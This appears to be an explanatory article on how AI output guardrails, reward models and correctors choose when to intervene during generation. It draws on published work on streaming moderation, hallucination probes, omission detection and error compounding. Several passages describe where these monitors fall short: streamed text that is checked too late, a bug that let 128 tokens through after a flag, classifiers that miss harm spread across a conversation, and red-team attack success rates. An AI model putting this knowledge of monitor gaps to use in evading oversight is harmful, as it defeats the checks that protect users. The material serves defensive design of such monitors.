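# Choosing When to Intervene in Generated Text: Token, Sentence, Reasoning Step or Whole Response

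## What an overseer can act on while a model writes

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated tutors run on such models. Because some of what the models write is wrong or dangerous, developers often run a second system beside the model, here called an overseer, that judges or changes the text.

An overseer can act after every word, sentence or reasoning step, or once the whole answer exists. Waiting gives it more text to judge, but in the meantime a user may read the bad part, or the model may build more text on a mistake. How much waiting helps or hurts depends on how models generate text and how the text reaches the user.

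### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the program appends it to the text. The loop ends, as *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster generation, describes it, when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the $T$ tokens of the response, the probability of the response is a product with one factor per step:

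$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, so it has to write in sequence. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the basic limit on its speed. Some newer methods produce several tokens per step, so the smallest piece an overseer receives from them is a handful of tokens.

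The text written so far, $y_1,\dots,y_t$, is a prefix. An overseer can intervene early only because it can read a prefix before the rest of the response exists. But a prefix often leaves open what comes next. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which describes a classifier that can stop harmful responses, gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". This could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

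One way to put a number on such a prefix is to have the model finish it many times. Each sampled continuation is a rollout. With $N$ rollouts, and $h = 1$ for a harmful result and $0$ otherwise, the estimate is just an average:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h(\text{rollout}_j)$$

If 3 of 20 rollouts from a prefix produce a working harmful procedure, the prefix scores 0.15, although it contains nothing harmful yet. A half-finished piece of mathematics can be scored the same way, by the fraction of rollouts that reach the right answer.

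Sampling 20 rollouts at every position of a 160-token response produces 3,200 continuations, so rollouts suit the preparation of training data better than live use. According to Lenin and colleagues, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used them to prepare training data. It sampled continuations from every prefix of an unsafe response, scored them with another classifier, and looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to predict, from the prefix alone, how harmful the likely continuations are.

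### Streaming, and text that has already left

A model writes token by token, but its text can reach the user all at once or in pieces. OpenAI's developer guide explains that by default the company's interface generates the entire output before sending it in one response. With streaming switched on, the interface sends each piece while the model is still producing the rest. In the guide's sample output, a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on.

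OpenAI warns in the same place that partial text can be harder to moderate. A developer who requests moderation scores with a streamed response gets them only after the full output is available. An application that streams text and relies on those scores is therefore checking text the user has probably finished reading.

An overseer can still delete text after it has appeared on the screen. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, put politically sensitive questions to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for the broadcaster DW. An English question about the camps in Xinjiang produced a 677-word answer, which disappeared two seconds later and was replaced by "Let's talk about something else." The deletion came too late to keep the text from a reader who wanted it, since Li could still report the word count and quote phrases from the answer. The article does not establish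 what triggered the deletion.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that when an overseer judges only complete responses, the service must either show text immediately and risk showing users harmful output before withdrawing it, or check first and make every user wait, including the large majority who asked for nothing harmful.

Stopping a response midway limits how much text reaches the user but doesn't retract what was already sent. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, covers the case in which a classifier ends a response partway. The sample response contains the partial text and a stop reason of "refusal". The application must then remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the old context leads to more refusals. The delivered text can therefore remain in the model's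 context as well as in the user's view.

### Three kinds of overseer and four units

A guardrail is a classifier that can block or stop a response. A reward model gives text a score, which developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. A corrector replaces part or all of a response.

Guardrails, reward models and correctors differ in how urgently they must act. Guardrails often run while a user is reading. Reward models mostly run when no user is reading, so a late score wastes computing time or makes a training signal less precise, but there is no text to take back. Correctors fall between the two, since the service must either delay the text until the correction is ready or let the user see the answer change.

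The stretch of text after which an overseer may act is its unit of intervention. Suppose a model has to price an $80 coat at 15% off, and writes three lines:

1. The discount is 15% of 80. That is 12.
2. Take it off the price. 80 − 12 = 78.
3. The coat costs $78.

The right price is $68. The four units cut this solution differently.

| Unit | The overseer may act after | What it can single out here |
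|---|---|---|
| Token | each word or fragment | the number "78" in line 2 |
| Sentence or chunk | a punctuation mark or a set number of tokens | "80 − 12 = 78." |
| Reasoning step | one inference, in practice often a line break | the whole of line 2 |
| Whole response | the end-of-sequence token | the solution, with its wrong price |

A fault's onset is the first point where it is present, here the "78" in line 2. Everything up to the equals sign is fine. A process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, would ideally give line 1 a high score and line 2 a low one. An outcome reward model, which scores the finished answer, would mark the solution down without locating the error. A corrector could replace the "78", but it would also have to fix line 3, since the model copied the mistake there.

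### A schedule of checks

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a paper on a guardrail that works sentence by sentence, give a compact way to write down when an overseer runs. For a response of $T$ tokens, the schedule is a list of positions:

$$\Gamma = (\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_K), \qquad 1 \le \gamma_1 < \dots < \gamma_K \le T$$

After token $\gamma_k$, the overseer receives the prompt and the prefix so far, and returns a judgement. The schedule $(1, 2, \dots, T)$ checks every token, so $K = T$. The schedule $(T)$ checks only the finished response, so $K = 1$. A sentence-level schedule runs the overseer whenever a sentence ends, and once more at $T$ if the response stops mid-sentence. A schedule for reasoning steps works the same way, but uses line breaks instead of full stops.

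An overseer can use only the text written so far to decide whether to run a check now (in probability terms, each $\gamma_k$ is a stopping time). This allows checking after every full stop but not at the halfway point, because the final length $T$ is unknown while the model is still writing.

The responses on which Yu and colleagues measured delay averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, or about 10 tokens per chunk. For a response of that length, an overseer would make 160 checks at the token level, 16 at the chunk level or 1 at the whole-response level. If the chunks are exactly equal and a fault begins at token 43, a token-level overseer could flag it at that token, a chunk-level overseer at token 50 and a whole-response overseer at token 160, which are delays of 7 and 117 tokens for the latter two. These are best cases. At token 43, the overseer sees only one token of the fault, which may well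 not be enough to recognise it.

The computation needed for token-level checking depends on how the overseer processes the text, not just on the number of checks. Li and colleagues point out that some existing tools take a classifier built for complete responses and run it again on each longer prefix, re-encoding the earlier text every time. On the 160-token response, leaving the prompt aside, such a tool processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 160 = 12{,}880$ tokens. Sixteen chunk checks done the same way process 1,360, and a single final check processes 160. A classifier that keeps its intermediate results can score every position while processing each token once, so its total is also 160. HaloGuard 2.0 scores every response token in a single pass.

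### Four choices behind one label

The designer of a "token-level" overseer still has to decide how much text the overseer reads, how often it gives a score, how much text the system holds back or changes when the overseer acts, and what span of text the training labels describe. These choices can vary separately, but a comparison between two units, such as tokens and sentences, often changes several of them at once.

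Most token-level guardrails read each token in context, although Yu and colleagues' objection that they work from fragmented meaning suggests a classifier looking at one word in isolation. At token 50, a token-level guardrail typically has the prompt and all 50 tokens, the same text that a chunk-level guardrail has at that point. The token-level design adds nine earlier chances within the chunk to raise an alarm, rightly or wrongly. Some guardrails read less. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an output classifier, built at Anthropic, that sees the response without the prompt.

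A system can score text often without acting on every score. Li and colleagues' guardrail, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores each token as it arrives but ends the response only after it has counted $k$ harmful tokens, where the operator sets $k$. Conversely, a process reward model can run just once, on a finished solution, and return a separate score for each step.

An operator can change how much text to hold back without changing the classifier. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for guardrails on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In synchronous mode, the service buffers one or more chunks and releases them after checking them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, checks them in the background, and can block only later ones. AWS says synchronous mode is more accurate because every chunk is scanned before the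 user sees it, but that reason concerns what the user is exposed to, not the quality of the judgements. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking of sensitive information, presumably because a chunk can't be masked after it has been sent. *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's documentation for its guardrail toolkit, describes full checking before display as the default and warns that a violation may briefly appear with streaming.

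Even when the classifier works, the system can keep releasing text after the output is flagged. When Sharma and colleagues tested the defence with outside attackers, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the flag, enough to make up most of a 160-token response, and one attack looked at first like a complete break of the defence.

The choice of labels is the least visible to outsiders. Li and colleagues trained their monitor on both token and response labels, but they derived the token labels from judgements of whole sentences. A language model marked sentences as harmful, and a rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them. For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues labelled every token from the onset of harm onward as unsafe. But in their first training set, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so for about 98% of the unsafe examples,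 the token labels carried no more information than one label on the whole response.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to Anthropic's earlier guardrail. The system includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, and each of the four choices covers a different span of text. The probe gives a score at every token, based on the prompt and the response so far. In the streaming setting it was designed for, one flag blocks everything after it. The probe's training labels apply to the prompt and complete response as a whole.

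| System | Reads | Scores | When it flags | Labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier, Sharma and colleagues | response so far | every token | stream stops | whole response |
| Probe, Cunningham and colleagues | prompt and response so far | every token | all later text blocked | whole exchange |
| Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues | prompt and response so far | every token | stream stops after $k$ harmful tokens | tokens and whole response |
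| HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues | prompt and response so far | every token | application decides | each token, from the onset |
| SentGuard, Yu and colleagues | prompt and response so far | end of each chunk | held chunk blocked or revised | sentence-level prefixes and full conversations |

Cunningham and colleagues work through what happens when a classifier scores each token but its training labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same harmless prefix, and only one goes on to harmful content. The prefix then counts once as harmful and once as harmless. If the classifier gives it a score of $q$, the standard training loss over the pair is $-\log q - \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.5$. More generally, the loss is smallest when a prefix's score equals the fraction of training exchanges starting with it that end in harm. This is the rollout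 average, taken over the training data instead of the model's own continuations.

Whether flagging a harmless prefix in anticipation of a later violation is a defect depends on the job. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as one, since the prefix is harmless and a single flag cuts off the response, and they weight the loss so that the probe can score such a prefix as safe without penalty. *Predict, Don't React* aims for these early flags because they let the guardrail step in before any violation appears. If the violation begins at token 43, an alarm at token 30 is a successful forecast, but it counts as a mistake when measured against onset labels, which mark token 30 as safe.

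## Matching the unit and its context to the fault

A designer has to work out where each kind of fault sits and how much text an overseer must read to recognise it. That amount is very different for a wrong digit and a missing warning. In the coat example, the wrong "78" is a single number, but nobody could tell it was wrong without the "80 − 12" before it.

Suppose a fault begins at token $o$, its onset, and the text first contains enough to recognise it at token $e$. Forecasts aside, an overseer that runs at positions $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_K$ can act on it no earlier than the first check at or after $e$:

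$$\gamma^* = \min\{\gamma_k : \gamma_k \ge e\}$$

More frequent checks shrink the gap between $e$ and $\gamma^*$ but not the gap between $o$ and $e$, which depends on the fault. An overseer that never reads the text that reveals the fault will miss it no matter how often it checks.

For a leaked phone number, $e$ comes a few tokens after $o$. For an omission, both are the last token of the response, because the model could still supply the missing item until it stops.

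| Fault | What an overseer has to read | Units that can catch it | What misses it or comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked phone number, invented name | the number or name, with enough before it to know whose it is | token, chunk | a whole-response check finds it after a streaming user has read it |
| False claim | the clause or sentence | sentence or chunk; token, near the end of the claim | a detector that only looks for invented names, when every name is real |
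| Invalid inference | the step and the earlier steps it relies on | reasoning step; token, with those steps in view | a check of the step alone; a check of the final answer, if that happens to be right |
| Contradiction | both statements | any unit, from the second statement onward | a check that no longer has the first statement in view |
| Omission | the request or source, and the finished response | whole response | every earlier check |
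| Harmful overall purpose | the conversation | any unit, once enough of the purpose is visible | a check that reads each part in isolation |

### Names, numbers and other short faults

Many factual errors are only a few tokens long. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses based on supplied documents. People marked the passages in them that the documents don't support. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 such passages, with a median length of 5 tokens. About a tenth are a single token, and 9.2% are longer than 20. Unsupported tokens also cluster. A token that follows an unsupported one is also unsupported 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a token that follows a supported one.

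Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for faults of this size. They prompted models for long answers full of specifics, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date, citation or similar item (an "entity") as supported or not. On these labels they trained a probe that turns the model's internal activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$ into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity:

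$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes $\mathbf{h}_i$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small weights added inside the model.

The labels cover whole entities, which are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore first trained every token's score in an entity to match the label, then gradually shifted to requiring only the highest-scoring token to match. At test time, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

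AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the plain probe reached an AUC of 0.87 and the version with adapters 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold where 10% of real entities triggered a false alarm, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

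That 10% is a share of real entities and excludes alarms on the ordinary words between them. The labels are also noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling pipeline found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a live trial on short factual questions, they stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever any token's score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing made-up answers meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct ones. They don't yet consider the method reliable enough for production.

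The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and semantic entropy used none, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.71 mostly reflects the value of training. It is not evidence that tokens are a better unit than sentences.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to holding the unit fixed. It compares five untrained methods for scoring each token's uncertainty on the same 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which contain 18,785 labelled entities, 15% of them invented. Scoring tokens only by their improbability gave an AUC of 0.57, barely above chance. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. It uses more of the context by passing uncertainty from earlier tokens to the later ones that attend to them. But it also ignores everything except keywords, and some of the gain probably comes from skipping words such as "he" and "on",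 which this dataset counts as correct by default.

Yeh and colleagues also found that errors are more common towards the ends of sentences. The error rate was 9% in the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. If that pattern holds outside biographies, checking at the end of each sentence would catch many errors only a few words after they occur, so checking every token would save less time than the average sentence length suggests.

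### False claims, and what people can agree to mark

Many false statements consist of parts that are each accurate but wrongly connected. For example, Obeso and colleagues' pipeline marked the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, so any error lies in connecting it and the year to a particular person. A token-level probe could still raise its score at "1946", since the model's activations there carry information about the sentence so far. But training data for the probe is harder to label when no single entity is invented, and in such cases the pipeline tended to mark the whole phrase. Detection also gets harder as errors spread out. On *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models find wrong entities most easily, wrong relations between entities less easily, and errors that span a whole sentence least easily.

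For claims like these, annotators often can't agree on where the error starts and stops. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran into this when they asked people to mark the faults in answers of a few sentences. Two people marked each of 300 answers. They rarely chose the same boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error, and on whether a given part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Wu and colleagues set their units accordingly:

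- irrelevance, repetition and incoherence by sub-sentence, cut at commas and semicolons
- incorrect or unverifiable facts by sentence
- missing information by whole response

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) measures this disagreement on a benchmark in which several people marked the same texts. It scores each person's marks against the majority of the others using F1, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of errors found, and runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap earned partial credit. A detector that scored 0.29 on exact boundaries could therefore be as good as a human annotator. In a worked example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

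So comparing published scores for a token-level detector and a sentence-level detector can't show which unit works better. Token labels may also come from judgements of whole sentences, as with the Streaming Content Monitor. In one of the two datasets in *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on token-level detection, every token in a flawed sentence counts as flawed.

Wu and colleagues went on to train language models with their feedback, and one of their experiments isolates the unit unusually well. The task was to make GPT-2 less toxic, with an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. Write $P$ for its score, from 0 to 1. In the whole-response version, the model received a reward of $1 - P(y)$ at the end of its text $y$. In the sentence version, it received after each sentence $y_j$ the change in toxicity that the sentence caused:

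$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

When the sentence rewards are added up over the response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the toxicity before the first sentence minus $P(y)$. For a given prompt, this total differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant. Both versions use the same classifier but give the reward at different points in the text. Toxicity (the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts) was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. The sentence version had this advantage even though the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

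The experiment on answering questions changed more things at once. Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, each scoring one kind of fault at its own unit of text, and compared them with a single reward model trained on people's preferences between whole answers. Judges preferred the answers from fine-grained training in 30.5% of cases and those from preference training in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. This modest lead could come from using smaller units, separating the kinds of fault, or asking annotators a clearer question. Some evidence supports the clearer question, since the reward model for missing information picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time and the one for overall preference only 57.2%, although both scored whole responses.

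### Invalid steps and their premises

A reasoning step can be wrong in itself or follow correctly from an earlier mistake. In the coat example, line 3 would be correct if line 2 were true. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake like the one in line 2 a native error and one like line 3 an accumulation error. A corrector has to distinguish the two, because repairing only line 3 would leave the mistake in line 2.

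One study defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, and tests whether a model judges steps better when it reads only those earlier steps. First the model lists the premises of each step. It then checks each step alone for arithmetic errors, and with its premises for logical errors. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks a step as an accumulation error if the step is sound but at least one of its premises is not.

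With Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 71.4%, when the model read the whole solution so far, to 81.9% with premises only. Among solutions that reached a wrong answer, the gains depended heavily on the type of step:

| Type of step | Whole solution so far | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Native error | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% |

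The jump in the last row is partly due to the program. With the whole solution in view, the model had to identify accumulation errors itself. In the premises version, it only had to find the native errors and the premises, and the program then used a fixed rule to identify accumulation errors. The rise for native errors better indicates the effect of the shorter context, though the instructions to the model changed there too. Smaller models did not always benefit. On harder competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, largely because it began to reject correct steps.

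An overseer can catch a fault in a reasoning step by judging individual tokens rather than the whole step. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that free-form solutions often have no clear boundaries between steps, and trained detectors to mark the faulty tokens directly. Four language models marked the errors in the training solutions, and the detectors learned from a weighted average of their marks. On four mathematics benchmarks, the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, had token-level F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.69. QwQ-32B, which is four times the size but did not have this training, scored 0.51 to 0.56 when prompted to do the same job. The reference marks came from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those models about which tokens are at fault.

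Obeso and colleagues also tested their entity probes on mathematics without retraining them, using the highest token score as the score for each solution. The probes with adapters separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.88. Token scores can therefore be used to judge a whole response. This result doesn't show that the highest-scoring token was where the mistake lay, because the researchers checked only whether each solution was correct.

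### What is missing, and what conflicts

Detecting a contradiction requires a long context, but the check need not wait until the response is finished. Suppose an answer includes instructions to take a tablet with food and, four paragraphs later, to take it on an empty stomach. Each instruction is fine on its own, but they conflict once the second is written. Even a token-level overseer can catch the conflict at that point, provided the first instruction is still in its context.

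Detecting an omission requires both the whole response and its source, and even with both, language models are poor at it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They built pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, then gave a language model the transcript and each note in turn to score. Across eight ways of setting up this judge, it scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so 50% is chance.

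The results were worse when the judge had no intact version of the note for comparison, as in a live service. The best design that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, and that difference is within the noise. The judge had the full transcript and the finished note, so neither the unit nor the context was too small. Fox and colleagues suggest that asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point to.

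They therefore reversed the check, having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. Combining both steps in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the note repeated the fact under another heading.

The main tests ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off, to match the usual budget for such checks. A judge from a second model family, whose reasoning could not be switched off, caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms in one of the original designs. The difficulty with omissions therefore varies with the judge, and perhaps with how much reasoning it can do. The second judge still caught added and altered text far more easily.

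The asymmetry also appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two valid ones deleted. Two older open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. A 72-billion-parameter model recovered 38% of the deletions but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every key that had nothing wrong with it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) documents that models also struggle with plain deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes.

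Training that rewards only small units also misses omissions. When Wu and colleagues dropped the reward for completeness and kept the ones for sentences and sub-sentences, the model's answers became concise and factual but left out relevant information. Dropping the relevance reward instead made the answers about three quarters longer, with a lot of text copied from the source passages. A whole-response reward for completeness therefore needs a local reward to discourage padding.

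### How much of the conversation to read

Harm can be spread over a conversation so that no part looks harmful alone. An overseer that checks each part separately will then pass them all, whether the parts are tokens, sentences or finished responses.

Anthropic's earlier safeguard had this weakness because its output classifier checked the response without the prompt, while a separate classifier checked only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes, using the whole conversation so far as context each time.

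Paid outside attackers tested both systems by looking for a method that would work on eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
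| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1, after 100 hours |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
| Model that checks responses | a smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Model under guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as cutting successful attempts by more than half and attributes the improvement to the classifier seeing both sides of the conversation. That explanation is plausible, but the last two rows of the table show that the model reading the responses was also larger, which accounts for the extra computation and could account for some of the improvement. The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier work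 had found that the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attacks. Running the same classifier with and without the prompt would separate the effect of context from that of size.

The counts are also small. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the 15 failures fell at random in proportion to the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. The longer search time and lower refusal rate also favor the exchange classifier, and there is a clear reason why reading both sides of the exchange should help, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

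Mukherjee and colleagues got better results by showing the model less context, but they were working with mathematics solutions, where the steps outside the premises are mostly a distraction and nobody put them there to mislead the checker. An attacker can choose where to put the meaning, so a guardrail that discards text to save money or reduce distraction may discard the part that makes the rest dangerous. The case for trimming context is therefore strongest where the writer has no reason to hide anything.

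The exchange classifier reads the entire conversation and can still stop a response within a batch of tokens. A designer worried about a harmful overall purpose can therefore pair a small unit of action with a long context, without holding every response until it is finished. Reading the whole conversation takes extra computation, which Cunningham and colleagues later reduced by first screening the traffic with a classifier that needs less. This approach does not work for omissions, because earlier text cannot show what the model will have left out when it stops.

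## How errors and false alarms accumulate over a text

The usual argument for intervening early and checking often is that mistakes accumulate as a text gets longer. False alarms also accumulate with repeated checks, which is a reason to check less often.

### The geometric model

Suppose a model gets each unit of text wrong with probability $e$, independently of every other unit. A text of $n$ units is then free of error with probability

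$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token is independently wrong with probability $e = 0.01$, the chance that a text contains no errors is 37% at 100 tokens and 20% at 160. The size of the unit doesn't change this result, since ten chunks of ten tokens, each wrong with probability 9.6%, also give 37%.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula on a 2023 slide to argue that models that write token by token are doomed. He included the condition "assuming independence of errors" and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

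If one error ruins a text, all the tokens after it are wasted. In the 100-token example, 63% of responses contain an error, and the first error in those responses comes at token 42 on average. A perfect token-level overseer that stopped them there would save an average of 58 tokens per response, while a whole-response overseer would save none.

The result depends heavily on $e$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a text can get before its chance of being faultless falls to $s$:

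$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

A text has an even chance of being free of errors at 69 units when $e$ is 1%, and at 693 units when $e$ is 0.1%. In tests, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, could add 2,176 numbers in one go and get the right total at least 80% of the time. If the formula held, that would mean an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether trained models follow the formula. The formula assumes that errors are independent, every unit carries the same risk and the model never recovers. Some recent theory keeps the last assumption, including *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

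### Unequal risk and clustered errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea of equal risk. They argue that errors sit mostly at a few key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, while grammar and context make the rest easy to predict. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

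They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. Suppose, then, that a 100-token text has 9 key tokens, that all errors fall on them, and that the average error rate is still 1% per token. Each key token is then wrong 11% of the time, and the text is faultless with probability 35%, slightly worse than under equal risk. Concentrating the errors does not help by itself. What matters is how $k$ grows with length:

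| Assumption | Key tokens in 1,000 | Chance that 1,000 tokens are faultless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk at every token | – | 0.004% |
| Key tokens stay at 9% of the text | 90 | 0.002% |
| Key tokens grow with the square root of length | 28 | 3.7% |
| Key tokens stop at 9 | 9 | 35% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that $k$ grows more slowly than the text, as in the last two rows. But their most direct evidence is a share of tokens, and if that share stays constant as the text gets longer, $k$ grows in proportion to its length and the decay is exponential again. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates on the same benchmark. Their model is therefore a reason to distrust the 37% figure for long texts, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

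The evidence against independence is firmer. Unsupported tokens in RAGTruth tend to cluster, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) finds that dependence on the previous token is enough to describe the pattern. At the rates given earlier, about 5.7% of all tokens are unsupported in the long run. If these tokens occurred independently, only 0.3% of 100-token answers would contain none. Because they cluster, about 52% contain none.

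The chance that a text contains no errors still decays exponentially with length, because each clean token carries a 0.6% risk of starting a run of errors. The decay rate depends on how often runs start, and an overseer that stops a run early prevents only the rest of that run.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Small errors can therefore compound, because they can leave the model continuing text unlike its training data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that this compounding is avoidable in principle, although there is a limit to how much efficient training algorithms can reduce it.

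Sinha and colleagues measured the effect with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

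A wrong total carries over to the next turn, so Sinha and colleagues scored each addition relative to the model's own previous total. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of a long context alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

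Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but they got worse when those turns did contain errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from their context reduced it.

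Self-conditioning strengthens the case for correcting errors early. In the geometric model, stopping early only saves wasted text, but if earlier errors make later ones more likely, replacing a wrong line also makes the following lines more reliable. A guardrail that flags the line but leaves it in the context does not provide this benefit.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, so the result may be weak evidence about errors inside a single chain of reasoning, where each step has to use the ones before it.

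### How often models repair their own errors

If a model can recover from an error, stopping at the first one throws away some answers that would have turned out right. Let $r$ be the chance that a response containing at least one error still ends correctly. Then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = (1-e)^n + r\,[1-(1-e)^n]$$

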